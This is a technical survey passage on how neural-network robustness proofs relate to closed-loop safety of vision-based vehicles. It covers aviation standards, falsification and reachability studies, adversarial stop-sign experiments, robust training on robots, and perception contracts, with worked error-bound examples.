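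The reply fairly describes what the researchers claim. The comparison with a brake test is less convincing, because a garage can test the steering too. Of the four missing premises, only tolerance has a well-established method of proof, since control engineers have studied the effect of bounded errors for decades. Proving the other three requires knowing what the camera will record. Engineers turned to robustness because they lacked that knowledge, so the premises it leaves unproven are largely the ones that made perception hard to verify.

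A weaker version of the reply treats robustness as evidence of safety, because a more robust network is safer if other things are equal. This is true of the bound derived above, which grows with r + δ, when r is fixed. But training for robustness usually reduces accuracy, as the CIFAR-10 networks showed, so r often isn't fixed. If such training lowers δ from 0.5 to 0.2 metres and raises r from 0.2 to 0.6 metres, the total error rises from 0.7 to 0.8 metres. For the vehicle with a = 1.1 and k = 0.3, the limit on the deviation then rises from 1.05 to 1.2 metres, even though the robustness score has improved. Robustness isn't strictly necessary for safety either, since some loops stay safe with a fragile network.

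### What standards and regulators ask

The published standard that deals most directly with such proofs is ISO/IEC 24029-2, the second part of ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Its first edition has been in force since August 2023. It provides a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. A company can follow the standard to organise a sound proof about its network, but the stated scope is limited to that component. It doesn't include a vehicle's safety requirements or whether a given ε and δ are good enough for them.

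In aviation, robustness is one part of a larger safety case. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that an AI-based system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. In a discussion paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA includes robustness testing in that evidence, along with requirements definition, verification and validation, and performance monitoring. EASA also commissioned the MLEAP research project, which it says investigated how representative the training data are, what can guarantee generalisation to new data, and how robust the model and the learning algorithm are. The work on data and generalisation is relevant to the coverage and accuracy premises, which a robustness proof does not establish.

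EASA is still developing its detailed guidance on AI. Issue 02 of its concept paper covers machine-learning systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comments until 12 August 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Binding rules are being developed separately. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026 and the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will connect the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that safety impact will help determine how demanding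 the assurance requirements are, as it does for conventional systems.

The US-based SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are jointly writing the industry standard that would cover a network like TaxiNet, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for the accompanying use cases.

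SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the standard's seventh draft to the American aviation regulator, shows that the draft starts from the system. Developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment to work out what happens to the aircraft if a function fails. They then set system-level requirements that guide the performance, data quality and development process of the machine-learning part. The first issue covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes any function assigned an assurance level above C in the hazard assessment. Levels A and B are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, so no proof about the network would bring such a function within the standard's scope.

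A 2024 NASA report on evidence for certifying machine learning arranges the argument in the same order. Confidence in the properties of the model and its data helps assure the component that contains the model. That component must contribute correctly to the system's functions and must not contribute to failures of the aircraft. The European space handbook on machine learning, ECSS (2024), uses separate figures to illustrate robustness to input variation and the robustness of a closed loop with a neural network.

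An aviation developer who follows this order would derive δ from the aircraft's limits. With a = 1.1 and k = 0.3, keeping the lasting deviation within 1.5 metres allows a total error of 1.5 × (1 − 0.8) / 0.3 = 1 metre, which r and δ have to share. With k = 0.15, the total falls to 0.5 metres. The radius ε would have to come from the conditions in which the aircraft may taxi. Researchers use an ε of 8/255 by convention, without deriving it from the aircraft's limits or its taxiing conditions.

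## What closed-loop experiments show

A vehicle can be safe even if its perception network isn't robust at every image. Suppose a braking network's distance estimate jumps from 55 to 60 metres when one pixel changes slightly. This violates local robustness with δ = 1 metre, but a controller that starts braking at 30 metres gives the same command either way. Experiments on whole vehicles, most of them simulated, give some idea of which errors cause accidents.

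### Finding the states where an error matters

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes a search for collisions in a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. This is called falsification because it looks for a run that violates the specification, which here is that the car never hits a stationary car ahead. The moving car starts at up to 40 miles per hour (18 metres per second) and up to 60 metres from the stationary one. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, a network that classifies camera images has to warn the braking system.

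The images have 1000×600 pixels in colour, so there are far too many possible images to search directly, and the first step doesn't use the network. The researchers simulate the car at different combinations of speed and distance, with a perfect classifier that always recognises the obstacle and with one that always misses it. If the car crashes even with the perfect classifier, better perception wouldn't help. If it stays safe with the classifier that always misses, no perception error can cause a crash. The network matters only for the remaining combinations, which they call the region of uncertainty.

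This reasoning works for braking, because the worst a classifier can do there is miss the obstacle every time. In steering, a mix of right and wrong answers might do more harm than consistently wrong ones, so the same two simulations could fail to reveal dangerous states.

The second step looks for misclassified pictures in the region of uncertainty. The pictures show a car on a desert road and vary in only three ways: the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. From 1,000 evenly spread samples, the researchers build a simple function that predicts where the network fails. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. They then simulate the whole system with such pictures. The margin in these results is positive if the car stays clear of the obstacle and negative if it collides:

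| Starting speed | Starting distance | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | no collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | no collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | no collision |

AlexNet missed the obstacle in all six cases, but only three ended in a collision. In two of those three, the researchers moved the obstacle sideways to where AlexNet recognises it, keeping the speed and distance the same. The car then stopped in time, so AlexNet's failure to recognise the obstacle had caused these two collisions.

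Inception-v3, which classified more of these pictures correctly, missed the car in one picture but got similar pictures right. Robustness verifiers are designed to find isolated errors like this one. But the car was 4.88 metres away, where the braking system relies on radar, so the error did not affect which runs ended in a collision.

The number of harmless errors depends on what else the vehicle can rely on. In a second experiment, braking depended solely on a camera network that detected cows on the road. The network was 95% accurate on its validation images, but most of the misclassified images that the search found led to a collision.

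The search can miss failures because the simple function disagreed with AlexNet on about 9% of 300 test pictures and with Inception-v3 on about 17%. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same division of the problem could support proofs. A verifier would then need to examine the network only on images from the region of uncertainty.

### Hidden stop signs and braking distance

Researchers who attack object detectors usually report the share of frames in which the detector misses the object. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether such misses make a car run a stop sign. They printed signs altered by three published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors recognised them at each distance. They then used these rates in a driving simulator with complete tracking,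 planning and control software, and did ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour.

Averaged over all distances, the detectors missed the altered signs between 5% and 71% of the time, depending on the attack and the detector. Yet in every setting where the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign, it also stopped for the altered ones.

The attacks worked mainly at long range. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames when it was 15 to 20 metres away. The tracker, which stores detected objects from one frame to the next, therefore had the sign in memory before the car had to brake.

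The highest miss rate, 71%, is also weak evidence that the attack works. YOLOv2, the detector in that test, recognised no ordinary signs beyond 20 metres. Its miss rate for the ordinary sign, averaged in the same way, was 66%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then directed the attacks at the distances where a miss could still affect braking. These are the results at 25 miles per hour:

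| Detector and attack | Missed, all distances | Missed, critical distances | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| YOLOv2, redirected | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, redirected | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% |

The redirected attack on YOLOv3 and the original attack on YOLOv2 have almost the same overall miss rate, but the redirected attack made the car run the sign in 40% of trials, while the original attack never did. The miss rate at critical distances predicts the outcome better, though not reliably. A partly redirected attack on YOLOv2 had a miss rate of only 54.7% at those distances and still made the car run the sign in 90% of trials.

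Whether an attack makes the car run a stop sign depends on the rest of the vehicle as well as the detector. When the original attack was tested on a third detector, YOLOv5, at 35 miles per hour, the car never ran the sign if it could brake at 6 m/s². If it braked at 3.4 m/s², it ran the sign in up to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. Stopping at the lower braking rate takes about 36 metres instead of 20, so the car has to recognise the sign from farther away. The attack hid the sign in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 metres, but in only 12% of those between 20 and 25 metres. The detector's robustness score would be the same at both braking rates.

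The reassuring result for stop signs doesn't extend to pedestrians. With an existing attack printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt and no redirection, about 47% of simulated runs ended in a collision. The results table gives no collision rate for pedestrians in ordinary clothes, so it's unclear how many of these collisions the attack caused.

Even for stop signs, zero violations in ten runs is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The simulation may also underestimate the danger because it drops detections at random. Suppose a tracker discards a sign after six consecutive misses. If the detector misses 9.6% of frames independently, the chance that it misses all of six given consecutive frames is less than one in a million. On a real road, glare or a shadow can make the detector miss many frames in a row.

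### What robust training cost on robots

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network more robust. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested its effect on a real wheeled robot that follows a person. A camera network recognises gestures that switch the following on and off. The researchers trained it with attacks of different sizes ε, measured in grey levels, and counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched the robot's mode in seven scenarios:

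| ε in training | Accuracy on unaltered validation images | Accuracy on attacked training images | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 99.7% (no attack) | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 52.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 32.5% | 18 |

A change of two grey levels, which people can't see, made the network trained without attacks classify a stop gesture as a command to start. The network still did as well as any other in the scenarios, which included surgical masks and direct sunlight but no attacks.

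These results are weaker evidence against robustness itself. The task has three classes, so random guessing would give about 33% accuracy, and the network trained with ε = 2 reached only 32.5% on attacked images. It lost accuracy without becoming robust. The experiment therefore shows the harm from a failed attempt at robust training, but provides little evidence about how a truly robust network would perform.

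A second network on the same robot selects the direction of movement from 541 laser distance measurements instead of an image. Certified training produced three versions that were guaranteed never to select forward movement with an obstacle within 20 centimetres, each under a stricter definition of an obstacle. The uncertified version completed all seven driving scenarios, while the certified ones completed five, four and none, in order of increasing strictness. However, an attack could make the uncertified version drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead.

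The scenarios measure whether the robot manoeuvres correctly throughout, not whether it is safe, so a robot that does not move forward can fail without endangering anyone. According to Lechner and colleagues, the two less strictly certified networks failed only while driving forward, close to situations where the guarantee rules out driving forward.

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested whether newer methods had reduced the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. They trained networks to steer a simulated car from camera images, using attacks of up to eight grey levels. Each network drove 100 times in each of four conditions: summer and winter, which were in the training data, and autumn and night, which weren't. A run counted as a crash if the car left the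 road.

Most networks trained without attacks completed all 200 summer and winter runs. None of those trained with the larger attacks could drive safely, although a bigger network and a vision transformer did better than the rest. Adversarial training also made driving worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. The networks had therefore learned to resist small pixel changes but had become worse at handling a change of season, which a car is much more likely to encounter. The description of the driving runs includes no attacks, so the crash counts measure the harm robust training did to driving, but not its benefit against attacks.

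The study's gesture-recognition results are more encouraging than its overall conclusion, which is that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gains by an order of magnitude. The largest vision transformer, trained without attacks, classified 85.9% of new images correctly and withstood an attack on 20.8% of the validation images. With the best form of adversarial training, these figures rose to 88.9% and 89.7%. A smaller transformer trained without attacks was more accurate, at 94.1%, but withstood the attack on only 0.8% of images. For large networks, robustness may therefore require giving up only a few percentage points of accuracy. It is unknown whether the robot would operate more safely with the robust network, because the researchers evaluated these networks on stored images.

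### Failures without an attacker

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) searched for states from which a vehicle fails on ordinary images. Their method computes the backward reachable tube, which is the set of all starting states from which the closed-loop system eventually enters an unsafe state. The taxiing aircraft is in an unsafe state when it is off the runway, as in the benchmark.

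The researchers divide the state space into a grid with 101 values each for the cross-track error, the position along the runway and the heading. At each of the roughly one million grid points, a flight simulator renders the camera image once, and the network and controller turn it into a steering command. The method then works backwards from the unsafe states, using the stored commands to find which other states lead to them. This took about 6.5 hours. They estimate that simulating a separate run from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days.

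They repeated the calculation with perfect estimates. From some states near the edge, the aircraft leaves the runway even then, so the controller or the physics is responsible. The other failures come from the network:

- In the morning, about 110 metres along the runway, it mistook a marking at the side for the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking in the image, the aircraft taxied normally. It also did so at night, when the marking was too dark to confuse the network.
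- About 190 metres along, the aircraft left the runway at night because the centre line was too dim, but not in the morning.
- The failure region was larger to the right of the centre line, because the camera is on the right wing and sees less of the runway from there.

Local robustness wouldn't prevent the first failure, because a network can be robust around an image it interprets incorrectly. Average test scores can also fail to reveal this failure because it is rare in random simulation, where finding it once took 145 runs on average.

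The errors were also largest where the aircraft had least room to recover. When the aircraft is near the runway's edge and pointing outwards, its camera sees little of the runway, so the network has less information. Chakraborty and Bansal found the same problem with a wheeled robot indoors. When the robot was close to chairs and tables, they blocked much of its view, and it hit table corners and chair legs. It also tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow, through a glass door and into a wall that it mistook for free space. Changing the wall's colour corrected the robot's planned path.

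A simulated run can confirm each failure, but the method doesn't prove that the remaining states are safe. The grid points for the aircraft are 22 centimetres apart sideways and 1.5 metres apart along the runway, and a small marking could cause a failure between them. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a later study of the same taxiing task, uses discovered failures to retrain the controller and to train a monitor that switches to a fallback controller when it detects a likely failure.

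### Newer measures and the limits of simulation

Some recent work measures perception as the vehicle approaches a hazard instead of averaging over a test set. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) proposes measuring the greatest distance at which a detector's confidence is consistently above a chosen level. Engineers can compare this distance directly with the braking distance. In tests in clear daylight, rainy daylight and rainy nights, the variance of detectors' scores changed with distance, which a single average does not show.

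*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) also follows perception as a car approaches a critical point. Perception was still outside the required range as the car got close in two experiments, one with several extreme conditions combined and one with an altered stop sign. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a framework for testing perception modules and complete driving systems in dangerous situations, and notes that there is no clear definition of which situations to include.

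To isolate the effect of robustness, an experiment would compare networks that are equally accurate on unaltered images but have different proven values of δ. Each network would be tested with the same controller, with and without attacks. The robot experiments come closest, but accuracy changed along with the training, so they can't separate the effect of robustness from that of accuracy. The stop-sign experiments kept the detectors fixed and changed the attacks.

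The taxiing network was trained and tested on images from the same flight simulator, so the test images resembled its training images more closely than a real camera's would. On a real runway, the network could fail in ways the simulator can't reproduce, and some of the simulated failures might not occur. Testing can also miss rare crashes, since even 200 runs without a crash are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash rate of up to 1.5% under the simulated conditions.

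## Using a robustness bound in a safety proof

Testing measures a network's accuracy on the tested images but guarantees nothing about any others. In a safety proof, a robustness bound is mainly useful for extending test results to nearby images, which partly supports the accuracy premise beyond the tested images.

### From tested images to new ones

Suppose engineers have labelled images x_1, x_2 and so on, and know the state s_i in which the camera took each image x_i. They can run the network on x_i and measure its error, e_i = |p(x_i) − s_i|. Now the camera takes a new image x in state s, at a distance of at most η from x_i. If L is the network's Lipschitz constant, then

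|p(x) − s| ≤ |p(x) − p(x_i)| + |p(x_i) − s_i| + |s_i − s| ≤ Lη + e_i + |s_i − s|.

The term Lη comes from global robustness, e_i comes from testing, and the last term depends on how densely the labelled states cover the range. If a verifier has proved robustness for a single pair of ε and δ instead of a Lipschitz constant, δ replaces Lη when η ≤ ε. When η > ε, applying the bound repeatedly over steps of length at most ε through the image space gives (δ/ε)η + δ in place of Lη.

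For example, suppose L is 20 metres per unit of L∞ distance, η is 0.02, e_i is 0.3 metres and the two states are 0.25 metres apart. The error on the new image is at most 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.95 metres. The constant network has L = 0, but its measured error is 8 metres on an image taken 8 metres from the centre line.

### A grid over the runway

For the taxiing aircraft, suppose the labelled images cover 861 states (41 × 21), with cross-track errors from −10 to 10 metres in steps of 0.5 metres and headings from −10 to 10 degrees in steps of 1 degree. With a hundred environment conditions for each state, the set has 86,100 images. This is manageable for a simulator, since Chakraborty and Bansal rendered about a million images in their search for failures.

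Every position in the range is within 0.25 metres of a grid position. The vehicle with the stronger steering in the model above can tolerate a total error of 1 metre. If the largest measured error is 0.3 metres, subtracting both distances from this total leaves 0.45 metres for Lη. TaxiNet's mean error of 1.2 metres would exceed the total by itself. A useful network needs an L of about 20, because its estimates have to span 20 metres over images that are at most 1 apart. Therefore η can be at most about 0.0225, or just under 6 grey levels in every pixel.

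The grid is far too coarse for this. Suppose the painted line is 0.5 brighter than the tarmac, and moving 0.25 metres sideways shifts it by 5 pixels. Halfway between two grid positions, some pixels then differ from the nearest labelled image by the full 0.5, so Lη is 10 metres. A much finer grid nearly eliminates the position term and leaves nearly 0.7 metres for Lη, which allows η = 0.035. That is 7% of the contrast, so the line may shift by only 7% of a pixel, or 3.5 millimetres on the ground. The grid then needs steps of 7 millimetres and nearly 2,900 positions instead of 41. Shrinking the images allows a coarser grid because each pixel covers more ground, but it also removes detail.

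### New weather

Engineers can calculate roughly how the picture changes when the aircraft moves, but they have no comparable way to list every change that weather can cause. A hundred conditions might include ten levels of cloud, and an eleventh level between two of them probably gives an image close to the labelled ones. But a puddle that reflects the sun, or a shadow across the runway, may appear in none of the hundred. The largest possible η depends on the camera map c, and in the earlier example of a shadow that changes pixels by 0.2, Lη is 4 metres. Adding shadows of every width and position would multiply the number of images again, and the engineers still couldn't show that they had included every kind of weather.

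A vehicle can measure η for the current frame while it drives. Comparing a TinyTaxiNet frame with all 86,100 labelled images takes about 11 million subtractions. The vehicle could switch to a fallback if even the nearest image is too far away. But η doesn't determine |s_i − s|. The nearest labelled image might come from 2 metres left of the line and the current frame from 6 metres left, in light that makes the two look alike. A proof would still have to assume that the camera produces similar images only from similar states.

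### Keeping the vehicle near its training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, avoid measuring distances between images by comparing states. They treat the image as fully determined by the state, so the network's error is a function of the state, err(s) = p(c(s)) − s. Their main assumption is that this error changes gradually around each training state s_d. Within a radius r of s_d,

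|err(s) − err(s_d)| ≤ S·|s − s_d|.

The slope S describes the camera and the network together, so the bound does not depend on L or η separately. Calculating S from a robustness proof would usually give a value too large to be useful. In the runway example, pixels change by up to 10 units per metre of sideways movement, so L = 20 guarantees only that the slope is at most 20 × 10 + 1 = 201.

Dean and colleagues therefore estimate S by sampling states densely around each training state and taking the largest slope they observe, Ŝ. Samples can miss the steepest slope, so they add a margin:

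S ≤ Ŝ(1 + h/τ) + Λh/τ.

Here, every state within the radius is at most h from a sample, Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the error, and the steepest slope occurs at least τ from the training state. With Ŝ = 0.1, Λ = 0.9 and h one tenth of τ, S is at most 0.2. The number of samples grows with the dimension of the state, not with the number of pixels, so the method is practical for large images. But Λ and τ are unknown, and the samples can't confirm their assumed values.

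The error bound holds only near the training data, and the vehicle stays near the training data only if the errors are small. To handle this dependence, let E be the largest error during a run and D the largest distance from the training states. Let R₀ be the largest error at a training state, b the largest distance the vehicle would reach with perfect estimates, and g the largest factor by which the loop turns estimation errors into deviations. Then

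E ≤ R₀ + S·D and D ≤ b + g·E.

If S·g is below 1, substituting each inequality into the other gives

E ≤ (R₀ + S·b) / (1 − S·g) and D ≤ (b + g·R₀) / (1 − S·g).

The guarantee holds if this limit on D is no larger than r. An error affects only later states, so the argument can proceed frame by frame without assuming its own conclusion. (The paper prints the limit on E without the factor S before b, but the steps of its proof lead to the version here.)

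In the steering model with a = 1.1, g is 1.5 for the stronger steering and 3 for the weaker. If R₀ = 0.1 metres, S = 0.2, b = 0.5 metres and r = 1.5 metres, the stronger steering keeps the vehicle within 0.93 metres of the training states and the error within 0.29 metres. With the weaker steering, the limit on D is 2 metres, which is outside the region where the slope bound holds, so there is no guarantee.

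Dean and colleagues prove that, for some systems, the condition S·g < 1 is necessary as well as sufficient. In the steering model, for example, a network that underestimates every distance by a third has an error slope of 1/3. It reduces the weaker steering from 0.15 to an effective 0.10, which exactly cancels the growth of 10% per step, so the vehicle never returns to the line. Designers can keep S·g below 1 by limiting g, but a controller with a small g reacts less to its estimates, so it generally can't follow the intended path as closely.

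They tested such controllers on synthetic 64×64-pixel pictures of a blurred white circle and on 800×600-pixel dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. In both cases the controlled object was modeled as a point with a position and speed in each of two directions. For the dashboard images, they used a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images and, separately, a method that matches visual features against a database of about 200 images. Over 200 runs, the robust controllers kept the vehicle close to the training data, while standard controllers, designed without the condition, drove it away from that data until perception failed.

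This is good evidence that the controller can keep a network in the region where it works, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover changing weather. Dean and colleagues note that many of their results extend to image noise if the network's response to that noise is bounded. A robustness proof could provide this bound. If noise stays within ε and moves the estimate by at most δ, replacing R₀ with R₀ + δ gives a guarantee for noisy images.

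### A cruise controller with a certified network

In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues proposed bounding a network's response to image perturbations and using the bound to prove the controller safe. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* does this for a simulated car following another, using the distance network whose certified δ appears above.

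The car is safe while its distance d to the car ahead is between 0.5 and 1.9 and its own speed v is between 0.1 and 0.7. The lead car's speed v_r changes randomly between 0.2 and 0.6. Every tenth of a second, the controller sets the acceleration

u = 0.3617(d̂ − 1.2) − 0.8582(v − 0.4),

where d̂ is the network's estimate, and the state changes by

d ← d + 0.1(v_r − v) − 0.005u,  v ← v + 0.1u,

plus small allowances for errors in this model. (The printed equation omits the factor 0.1 before the lead car's speed. That is presumably a misprint, since the gap could otherwise grow by 0.2 in every step and the car could not keep up within its speed limits.)

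The error in d̂ has two parts. The first is the network's inaccuracy on unaltered images, taken to be the largest error in the dataset, 0.0730. The second is the change caused by a perturbation of up to 2/255 in every pixel, which the global robustness proof limits to 0.0568. The total is 0.1298.

They then compute an invariant set, meaning a set of safe states that the car can't leave under any permitted sequence of errors and lead-car speeds. Such a set exists for distance errors of up to 0.14. Since the distance error is at most 0.1298, a car that starts in the set stays safe.

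Perception error reduces the safety margin even when both cars drive at a constant speed. If the lead car drives at 0.2, the following car settles at the same speed, where the controller commands zero acceleration when d̂ is about 0.73. If the network overestimates the distance by 0.13, the true distance is only 0.60. That leaves 0.10 above the limit to cover changes in the lead car's speed and errors in the model.

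The proof needs the robustness bound of 0.0568. Without it, engineers would know the error on clean images but have no limit on how much error a perturbation could add.

The other inputs to the proof are weaker. The largest error in a dataset is a measurement, and another clean image could have a larger one. The nearest-sample bound would turn this measurement into a guarantee if every frame were within 2/255 of a dataset image taken at nearly the same distance, because the unused 0.0102 would cover the difference |s_i − s| between their distances. About 70 evenly spaced distances are enough to keep that difference small enough, and the network's developers had 100,000 training images. It is difficult, however, to show that every frame has such a dataset image. The proof also assumes that the car measures its own speed exactly, and it takes the limits on model error from simulations.

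The researchers also attacked the images with a one-step gradient method in more than 1,000 minutes of simulation. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the distance error never exceeded 0.14 and the car stayed safe, consistent with the proof. At 5/255, the error sometimes exceeded 0.14, but no unsafe state occurred, so the tolerance is somewhat conservative. At 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state. That perturbation is a fifth as large as the shadow described above, although an attack is designed to find the most harmful pattern.

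### Contracts between components

The cruise-control proof joins a result about the network to a result about the controller. Contracts make such connections explicit. A contract states what is assumed about a component's inputs and what is guaranteed about its outputs when those assumptions hold. Naik and Nuzzo (2020), in *Robustness Contracts for Scalable Verification of Neural Network-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, introduce contracts that assume the inputs are close and guarantee that the outputs are close. Engineers can choose what counts as "close", so these contracts cover many definitions of robustness. They also apply to networks that output control actions.

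To verify a contract, a solver searches for an input that satisfies the assumption and an output that breaks the guarantee. Naik and Nuzzo describe their algorithm as sound and complete for a class of these contracts. *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2021) extends the approach to the closed loop by combining the contract with input-to-state stability, a property that bounds the vehicle's deviation by a function of the largest error. For instance, with the stronger steering in the model above, the lasting deviation is at most 1.5 times that error.

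Writing the cruise-control proof as contracts shows that it also needs a bound on the network's error on clean images. The network's contract guarantees that a perturbation moves the estimate by at most 0.0568. The controller's contract assumes that the estimate is within 0.14 of the true distance. The guarantee doesn't imply the assumption, because it doesn't relate the estimate to the true distance. A third contract has to guarantee an error of at most 0.14 − 0.0568 = 0.0832 on clean images, and a robustness verifier can't prove that one. Contracts also let engineers replace the network without redoing the rest of the proof, as long as the new network's contract assumes no more and guarantees no less than the old one's.

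In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) build a network's contract from regions instead of choosing ε in advance. They group labelled training inputs into clusters of nearby inputs with the same true label. Each cluster determines the centre and radius of a ball, and Reluplex checks whether the network gives that label everywhere in the ball. If the network doesn't, the tool can still try to rule out particular wrong labels. For example, engineers might accept a green traffic light being read as yellow, but not a red one being read as green.

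On ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance network with five inputs, this produced 177 proved regions. The proofs rule out every wrong label in 125 of them and specific wrong labels in the other 52. One region contains all inputs within a Manhattan distance (the sum of the changes in the five inputs) of 0.28 from its centre. If all 177 were that size and none overlapped, they would fill about 8% of a space in which each input has a range of length 1.

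Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate the system proof with a car that must stop within 3 seconds when a traffic light turns red. Under the contract for the brakes and vehicle, the car stops within 3 seconds if the network reports red. The network's contract combines all the proved regions. Both contracts can be true while the car drives through a red light, because the camera may record the light in an image outside every region, where the network's contract guarantees nothing. The system proof therefore needs the regions to contain every image of a red light, and stating that condition requires defining "red light" in pixels.

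Păsăreanu and colleagues call their evidence conditional for this reason and propose a run-time guard that takes a fail-safe action whenever an image falls outside the regions. If the action is to stop, and no region labelled green or yellow contains an image of a red light, the guard extends the safety proof to images outside the regions, but missing coverage causes unnecessary stops. For 1000×600-pixel colour images, the number of possible inputs has more than four million digits, so a guard based on small balls around training images might stop the car at nearly every frame.

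### Why scattered local certificates rarely suffice

These proofs require different kinds of robustness. The cruise-control proof requires it at every clean image the camera may record, which the researchers established with a global proof over a limited range of images. Dean and colleagues' theorem requires a slope over states, and robustness only if the images are noisy. The region-based proof uses local certificates and a guard.

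The nearest-sample bound could also use local certificates. It always compares a new image with a labelled one, so local robustness at each labelled image is enough if the certified radius is at least η. Checking all 86,100 images is conceivable for a network as small as TinyTaxiNet, and would take about a day at one second per image.

A ball with ε = 8/255 is too small for the proof because it only covers pixel changes of up to 0.031, while the shadow changes pixels by 0.2 and the step between grid positions changes them by up to 0.5. Much larger balls would also contain images from other states, so certifying them would bring back the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Local certificates give no limit on the error for a frame outside every ball. A global Lipschitz bound still does, but at a distance of 0.2 that limit is 4 metres, which is too much for the taxiing aircraft.

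A global bound is therefore most useful where the scene hardly changes, as in the cruise-control simulation. Mitra and colleagues similarly observe that a single limit on the estimation error works in relatively stationary environments but becomes too restrictive as the environment varies more.

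## Safety proofs that model the camera or the perception error

A single limit on the estimation error must be strict enough for the state in which the vehicle tolerates the least error. Engineers can instead start from the system-level property and work out which estimates are safe in each state. The proofs in this section do this, or they verify the whole control loop with a model of the camera in it.

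### Perception contracts

A perception contract assigns to each true state s a set M(s) of allowed estimates, chosen so that the vehicle stays safe as long as every estimate lies in the set. The steering model s′ = a·s − k·ŝ gives a small example. Take a = 1.1 and k = 0.3, and require the vehicle to stay within 1.5 metres of the line. The next deviation is within the limit if

(1.1·s − 1.5) / 0.3 ≤ ŝ ≤ (1.1·s + 1.5) / 0.3.

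On the line, any estimate between −5 and 5 metres is safe. At 1.5 metres from the line, any estimate between 0.5 and 10.5 metres is safe, so the network may overestimate by 9 metres but underestimate by only 1. A single error limit for all positions would have to be 1 metre, which would rule out many harmless errors.

Mitra and colleagues divide the safety argument into two parts. Correctness means that the loop is safe when M replaces the camera and the network, and existing tools for control systems can prove this. Conformance means that the real estimates obey the contract:

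for all s and e, p(c(s, e)) is in M(s).

Conformance takes the place of the accuracy, coverage and perturbation premises in the robustness argument, and correctness takes the place of tolerance.

A network verifier can't check conformance because the condition includes the camera map c. So engineers test conformance on images for which the true state is known, taken from a simulator or from a vehicle with extra sensors.

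Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) construct contracts from such data in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. They divide the states into cells and, in each cell, fit a linear formula that predicts the network's average estimate from the true value, which captures any systematic bias. An optimiser then finds the smallest distance from the predicted estimate to one that would make the vehicle violate its requirement. The contract allows every estimate closer to the predicted one than that distance. They insert the contract into the controller's C code and prove the requirement with CBMC, a tool that checks C programs.

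They tested the method on a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings. The cells covered positions up to 1.2 metres from the lane centre and headings up to 15 degrees. Each cell had at least 300 training images from three types of road, by day and at dawn. They measured the share of new images on which the estimate satisfied the contract. With the finest division, this share exceeded 90% in several cells but was close to zero in others, including those around the lane centre.

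The shares are low near the centre because the requirement was that a combined measure of position and heading error never grow from one step to the next. A car exactly on course has zero error, so only a perfect estimate is allowed. Similarly, in the steering model, the requirement |s′| ≤ |s| allows only ŝ = 0 at s = 0, although any estimate up to 5 metres either way keeps the vehicle within its limit. A second test, on a farm robot driving between rows of crops, showed the same pattern.

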